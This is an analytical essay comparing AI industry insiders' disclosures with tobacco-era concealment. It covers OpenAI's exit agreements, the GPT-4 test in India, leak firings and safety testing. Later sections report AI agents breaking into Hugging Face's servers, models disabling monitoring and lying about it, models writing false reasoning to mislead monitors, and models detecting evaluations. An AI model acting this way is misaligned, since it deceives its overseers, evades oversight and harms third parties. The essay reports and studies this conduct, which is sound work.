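| Sharma, February 2026 | Pressure makes it hard to act on values | Values | Personal experience | He made no specific charge to answer |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Advertising will lead OpenAI to abandon its promises | Forecast of the company's conduct | The advertising plan and Facebook's history | Advertisements will carry labels and will not influence answers |
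| Coxon, September 2026 | AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives | Risk judgment, with a claim about private beliefs | Colleagues' remarks and public hacking incidents | Amodei mostly agreed with him |
| Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI relies on trial and error and takes too little care | Risk judgment, about adequate safeguards | Public incidents and his work on safety reports | Said it pauses training or holds back models when necessary |
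| Axios's sources, November 2026 | Some internal models are too dangerous to release | Mixed | Unnamed people's accounts of tests | OpenAI cited new safety requirements, and Anthropic cited a delay for security |

### Can a company hide a danger that its executives announce?

An insider could expose Brown and Williamson by comparing Addison Yeaman's memo with Thomas Sandefur's testimony. The same approach would not work for the claim that AI might kill everyone, because Altman and Amodei have already said publicly that they consider AI dangerous. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

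On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, under a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They wanted the court to stop the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups called the companies "frank" about the danger and cited executives' warnings as proof that the companies knew of it. The companies did not immediately respond to CBS News.

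The government needed millions of pages of internal documents to prove what cigarette companies knew, while the nonprofits can quote interviews to show what AI companies know. But knowing about a danger is only one condition for concealing it, and the nonprofits' own argument undermines the charge that AI companies hid this one. They are accusing the companies of going ahead despite knowing the danger, which is a dispute over whether the risk is acceptable.

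The executives' forecasts are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. Altman made his remark seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of faults in any current model. Amodei's 25% is a guess that covers many ways AI could go badly. The tobacco companies defended their denials as good-faith opinions, and AI companies could defend their warnings the same way. If the nonprofits win by quoting frank executives, other executives may decide to say less.

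The groups also cited better evidence. In an investor filing that week, Anthropic stated that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, this is the company's own statement, though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in case investors later sue. The complaint also describes models gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are evidence that companies do not fully control their current models, whatever their executives believe about future ones.

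Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that companies use the same warnings to protect themselves. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, he contrasts AI executives with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. Cigarette companies sowed doubt about a present harm, and even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. AI companies, he says, instead talk about a future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

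His main evidence is timing. In March 2023, while European governments were negotiating the AI Act, some executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules designed by the industry. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken the Act. This sequence fits his theory, but it does not show that the warnings caused her to change course, and he offers no document in which a company planned the distraction.

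A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Kayser-Bril's argument explains executives' warnings better than those of employees who leave. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he called for a ban that would hurt the whole industry. The ban was also unlikely to help the OpenAI shares he still owned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) countered the charge of hype by reporting that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months. This is evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

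But Kayser-Bril's argument suggests that a company can announce a danger and still hide facts about it. A battery company could print "may catch fire" on every box and still hide a test in which a battery did. Buyers would know that a fire was possible, but not that this model had already burned or that the odds were one in a thousand. Similarly, American cigarette packs had carried a health warning since 1966, yet Philip Morris still kept Victor DeNoble's nicotine experiments from other scientists in 1983.

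Bullock and Arnold describe how an AI company might do the same. In their hypothetical case, the company finds in a routine test that users could trick a new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Its chief executive could sincerely warn that same week that AI might end civilisation, but the company would still be hiding a danger, because nobody could learn from the warning that this model was unsafe.

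Admitting a general danger might even make specific facts easier to hide, if reporters and regulators take an executive's frankness about the distant future as a sign that the company is open about everything. The signatories of the 2024 letter credited AI companies with acknowledging the risks but, two paragraphs later, complained about what the companies did not disclose.

### Which parts of the forecasts can be tested

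Critics call these warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, according to Financial Express. Axios described the warnings from Anthropic's researchers as "impossible to validate or appraise". The objection is strong when a warning gives only a probability of extinction. Nobody would be left to check the forecast if the disaster happened, and a 10% estimate wouldn't be disproved if it didn't.

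Humanity's survival over the decade would be only weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose Hubinger's figure is rounded down to 10% and a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%. The chance of survival is then 0.9 on Hubinger's figure and 0.999 on the sceptic's, so survival would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. Even against an estimate of 50%, it would favour the sceptic by only two to one. The 200 reactor-years before Three Mile Island had the same weakness as evidence.

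Coxon's line about the end of the decade is harder still to test, because "could" does not commit him to any probability. He was more definite in the Wall Street Journal, where he said the world was on track for some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things might already be out of control by the end of 2027. If companies can still shut down and retrain all their models then, those scenarios will have been wrong. Similar forecasts have failed before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

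People can also test the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI reaches superintelligence by improving itself within ten years, a 50% chance that its developers then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. If progress stalled and the first figure fell to 10%, the total would fall to 2%. Norman Rasmussen's team estimated reactor risk in a similar way, but it had records of pumps and valves, and nobody has any record of superintelligence. Researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which bears on the first step, but any estimate of the last step rests almost entirely on judgment.

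Claims about present models are much easier to check. Coxon told Axios that models recognise when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. Researchers can test this claim by comparing how a model behaves on tasks that look like evaluations and on tasks that look like ordinary use. If Coxon is right, a model's good behaviour in safety tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

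An anonymous survey inside OpenAI and Anthropic, with answers sorted by seniority, could test whether Coxon and Marks described their colleagues accurately. It could use the same questions as a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which covered the field as a whole. According to Nolan, the typical machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

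Coxon's prediction that competition will make companies cut corners can also be tested, but mostly by people with access to company records. An employee could compare the safety tests a company promised with the ones it ran before a release. If the company had skipped some and told the public otherwise, the employee could report that fact without having to argue about how likely a risk is.

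## AI disclosures of facts the companies had kept back

Since 2024, insiders and reporters have revealed several facts that AI companies had kept to themselves. The best documented is that OpenAI used a contract to stop former employees from criticising it.

### An agreement that nobody could mention

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff. In a passage reposted by the blogger Simon Willison, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Such a threat is fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal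 aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

The agreement easily meets the four conditions for a concealment claim. Leaked copies prove it existed, and OpenAI knew about it because the company wrote it. OpenAI hid the agreement by making secrecy one of its terms. The agreement mattered to people deciding whether to take a job that paid largely in equity, and to anyone who took former employees' silence as a sign that OpenAI was being careful.

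A hypothetical example shows how much that silence could mislead outsiders. Suppose ten researchers have left and none has criticised the company. Each had a 30% chance of speaking out if the company's safety work was poor and a 5% chance if it was good. If they decide independently, their silence favours good safety work by 0.95^10 to 0.7^10, or about 21 to 1. Now suppose the agreement cuts both chances to a tenth. The same silence then favours good safety work by only 1.3 to 1, but an outsider unaware of the agreement will still read it as 21 to 1.

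It is harder to establish who at OpenAI knew about the threat. Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and apologised, saying he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Business Insider reported that one, dated 10 April 2023, showed Altman had signed incorporation papers. Gizmodo described the leaked papers as using equity as leverage over former employees. Altman's signature is good evidence that he received the papers but weaker evidence that he read them closely. The charge against the company doesn't depend on whether he knew, because other senior executives had signed too.

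After OpenAI said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements, insiders complained in July 2024 that the agreements also seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy that October, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The policy sends complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

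The number of people the agreement silenced is uncertain. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an advocacy group that supports insiders, cites a post on the internet forum LessWrong that put it at over 500, with only five publicly confirmed as released from the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

### Which model Microsoft tested in India

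In June 2024, Kokotajlo said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Platformer treated the complaint as weak, but it was a good claim to check because it depended on whether Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users before the model's release and whether Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had approved the test.

Microsoft has described the board, which it and OpenAI established in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Server records would show which model had answered users' questions, and the board's minutes would show what it had approved, so nobody had to estimate the probability of a disaster to check the disclosure.

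Part of the story was already public, though the identity of the model was not. Bing's chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have run into trouble with it months earlier. Some had described similar problems on Microsoft's question forum by late November 2022, according to Futurism, and a Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm that the company had been testing the chatbot before its launch. Semafor complained that Microsoft had not at first revealed the Indian test.

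Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news site's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. The New Yorker also reported that the tests had bypassed the safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, likewise reports that the board had not approved them. The two accounts may share sources. Microsoft says the board did review GPT-4, but that could refer to a later release.

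Kokotajlo was therefore right about the model and probably right about the missing approval. Whether Microsoft lied is less clear, because Shaw may have repeated what colleagues told him. Proving a lie would require evidence of what Shaw, or whoever briefed him, knew at the time.

OpenAI's part is also unclear. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. If Altman knew by then, he kept an important fact from the people supervising him. Hagey reports a more direct charge, that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Helen Toner, another board member, later learned that it had approved only one. That number could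 be checked against the committee's minutes. Toner has also said publicly that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

The test mattered to the people in India who used the model without knowing it, and to the board that was supposed to oversee safety. But it does not show that GPT-4 was dangerous, and it is only slight evidence for Kokotajlo's larger charge that OpenAI was racing recklessly. Microsoft's correction is a reason to believe his reports of what happened inside OpenAI, but his forecasts need separate support.

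### A breach that only the staff heard about

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The public learned of the breach about 15 months later from a New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

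Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper the executives' reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. They may have been right, but they did not call the FBI, which would have been a good way to check.

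OpenAI knew about the breach and kept it from the public, so the dispute is about whether outsiders needed to know. Customers whose data was safe had little need to know. Governments had a greater need if the stolen details could help a hostile state build dangerous AI, which is a judgment about risk. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, though it might speed up a bad actor later. If the same was true of what the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023, the breach was mostly a commercial problem.

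After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future systems at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

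Aschenbrenner's memo used a fact, the breach, to support a judgment about OpenAI's security. The breach proved that one intruder had got in, but an engineer could accept this and still think OpenAI's defences were reasonable for a company of its kind in 2023.

### Unfavourable research and shorter tests

Two years before the firings of October 2026, former staff were complaining about what OpenAI let its researchers publish. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's claim of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied in general terms about its safety record and did not address the charge. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who had led a team preparing for AGI, also reported problems over research he wanted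 to publish, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI broke up his team and moved its economists under a new chief economist.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that at least two researchers had quit. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote on leaving that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED relied on four people familiar with the matter and an internal memo from OpenAI's chief strategy officer. AIWI's summary, *Anonymous Sources*, goes further and states that OpenAI "suppressed" the research.

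Victor DeNoble had far better evidence of suppression than WIRED's sources, because he could name the paper that Philip Morris made him withdraw. The sources described a change in policy, but a claim of concealment first requires a particular fact, and nobody has publicly identified a finding that OpenAI knew and withheld. A company might reject a paper because it is weak, and outsiders cannot rule that out without seeing a rejected paper. The memo and the resignations still make the complaint worth investigating.

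Insiders have given more definite figures about testing. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut testing time for its flagship models from months to days. Fortune reported that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o. The Financial Times' sources also said that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. Anyone with access to the company's calendars and test logs could check these claims.

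Whether a few days is enough is a matter of judgment, but testers said that in an earlier six-month window they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A company could reply that automated tests can now find such capabilities much faster. It could test that claim by running them on the older model to see whether they find the same capabilities within days.

### Three researchers and a leak

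The most disputed case began on 1 September 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" and said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

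Three of OpenAI's safety researchers already shared that concern. Before joining the company, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that AI developers should preserve the written reasoning that people use to monitor models. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. In August 2026, Balesni and others proposed inside OpenAI that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Their proposal resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing his version.

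OpenAI had named Korbak to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He dealt with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak said they communicated through OpenAI's internal chat and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Within weeks of The Information's report, OpenAI began looking for the leaker. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

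OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that the company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI did not publish details.

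The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", though talking to METR was part of his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. She said Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason for the firings.

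The three say they exposed nothing, though people could easily remember them as insiders who lost their jobs for exposing a hidden design. The Information's source remains unknown. Whether OpenAI fired the three in retaliation is a separate question that requires evidence about why managers acted.

Both sides have poor evidence. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more pressure on AI companies, thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for three people whom OpenAI fired at the same hour. But a leak inquiry can find a different breach by each person it examines. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. OpenAI could still give an independent reviewer any other evidence it found.

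### The design and its importance

OpenAI's engineering records could show whether Astra does more of its reasoning out of sight, but how much this matters is a question of judgment. OpenAI's researchers used models' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which is good evidence that written reasoning is useful. But employees have said that some unreleased models write false reasoning to mislead whoever is monitoring them, so preserving the written record would not guarantee that people could trust it.

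The two sides disagree less on this judgment than the firings suggest. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping powerful models monitorable "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". A company acting alone might fall behind a rival that makes its models more powerful but harder to monitor, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what one company should do.

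OpenAI could keep the design a trade secret and still publish how often its monitors catch Astra misbehaving, compared with earlier models. It would be concealing a danger if it had found a sharp fall in that rate and told customers that monitoring was as good as ever, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The firings may also make such evidence harder to find. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Outside evaluators depend on those conversations, because a test log doesn't record which tests the staff wanted to run but couldn't. OpenAI says it already works with outside safety organisations and plans more collaborations.

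### When the victim can see the damage

The attack on Hugging Face became public without any insider's help. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI made this finding public before the end of the month. The 2023 breach, by contrast, stayed private for more than a year.

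The difference probably has more to do with who could see the damage than with any change in OpenAI's attitude. Hugging Face could detect an intruder on its own servers and had strong reason to report it. Outsiders could not have detected the theft from OpenAI's staff forum, nor could they detect an exit agreement or a shortened safety test. Insiders are most useful when a company's decision leaves no visible trace outside the company.

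Companies sometimes report what nobody else could have found. The Hans India reported that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that in one of them Astra lied about it. The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, but a company that volunteers an incident still chooses how much to tell. OpenAI allowed METR only a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack because a vice president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

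The nonprofit groups' lawsuit describes an intrusion into an Australian government health database. This case is harder to judge than the Hugging Face attack because a plaintiff's complaint does not establish who discovered the intrusion, or how long the developer and the government each took to report it. The timing matters to patients, who can't check the database for intruders themselves and depend on the developer or the government to tell them.

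### AIWI's collection

AIWI has published the largest set of AI cases, 22 of the more than 70 it found. Six involve named people and 16 rely on anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI classifies the concerns in the named cases as product safety risks or suppression of knowledge about AI-related risks.

AIWI's categories divide the cases by subject, not by whether the insider disputed a danger or exposed a hidden fact. Shane Jones, who works at Microsoft, warned that its image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. This is a product safety risk, but anyone with access to the generator could check his claim without a secret document or a forecast. AIWI files Kokotajlo's case under suppression of knowledge, although his main charge was that OpenAI was reckless. Timnit Gebru's case fits that label better, because Google executives blocked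 publication of her research on the risks of language models after her manager had approved it. That resembles what happened to DeNoble, but AIWI's summary does not identify any finding of hers that Google knew and the public didn't.

The collection is useful as a list of leads, but it can't show how common concealment is. AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection and chose the cases itself. It asked the whistleblowers to review their entries but did not contact the companies. It reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect. A warning that nobody noticed would probably not have been included.

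In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so this disclosure has stronger evidence than most. The company then revised the document, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Parents plainly had reason to know about the policy, whatever they believed about the risks of superintelligence.

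### Compared with tobacco

| Case | A particular fact? | Did the company know? | Did it hide or deny it? | Did it matter to people kept ignorant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes, in leaked documents | Yes | Yes, secrecy was one of the terms | Yes, to recruits and to people judging former staff's silence |
| GPT-4 test in India | Yes, Microsoft confirmed it | Microsoft did, but the spokesman may not have | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Yes, to users and OpenAI's board |
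| 2023 breach | Yes | Yes | Kept it from the public | Disputed |
| OpenAI's economic research | No finding identified | Unclear | Sources say it became more guarded | Depends on the finding |
| Astra's design | Reported, but OpenAI called the report confused | Yes, it built the model | Kept the design private | Disputed |
| Meta's chatbot policy | Yes, Meta confirmed it | Yes, senior staff approved it | Kept it internal | Yes, to parents and children |

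OpenAI's exit agreements meet all four conditions. Meta's policy does too, if keeping it internal counts as hiding it, and the Indian test probably does. But OpenAI hid a restriction on criticism, which is different from hiding a hazard. In the Indian test, the hidden fact was a missing safety review, and nobody has shown that the review would have found anything serious.

Meta's policy is the closest parallel to the tobacco case, because it concerned possible harm to a product's users. But it was a record of what Meta was willing to permit, not an experimental finding like DeNoble's on the effects of nicotine. No insider has yet produced documents showing that an AI company found a model seriously dangerous but told the public it was safe.

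No such document has become public, but that is only weak evidence that none exists. In early 1994, before Congress and the newspapers obtained Brown and Williamson's papers, there also seemed to be little public evidence that cigarette companies had lied about nicotine. AI companies still hold most of their own records, and the few outside evaluators they have let in see what the companies choose to show them.
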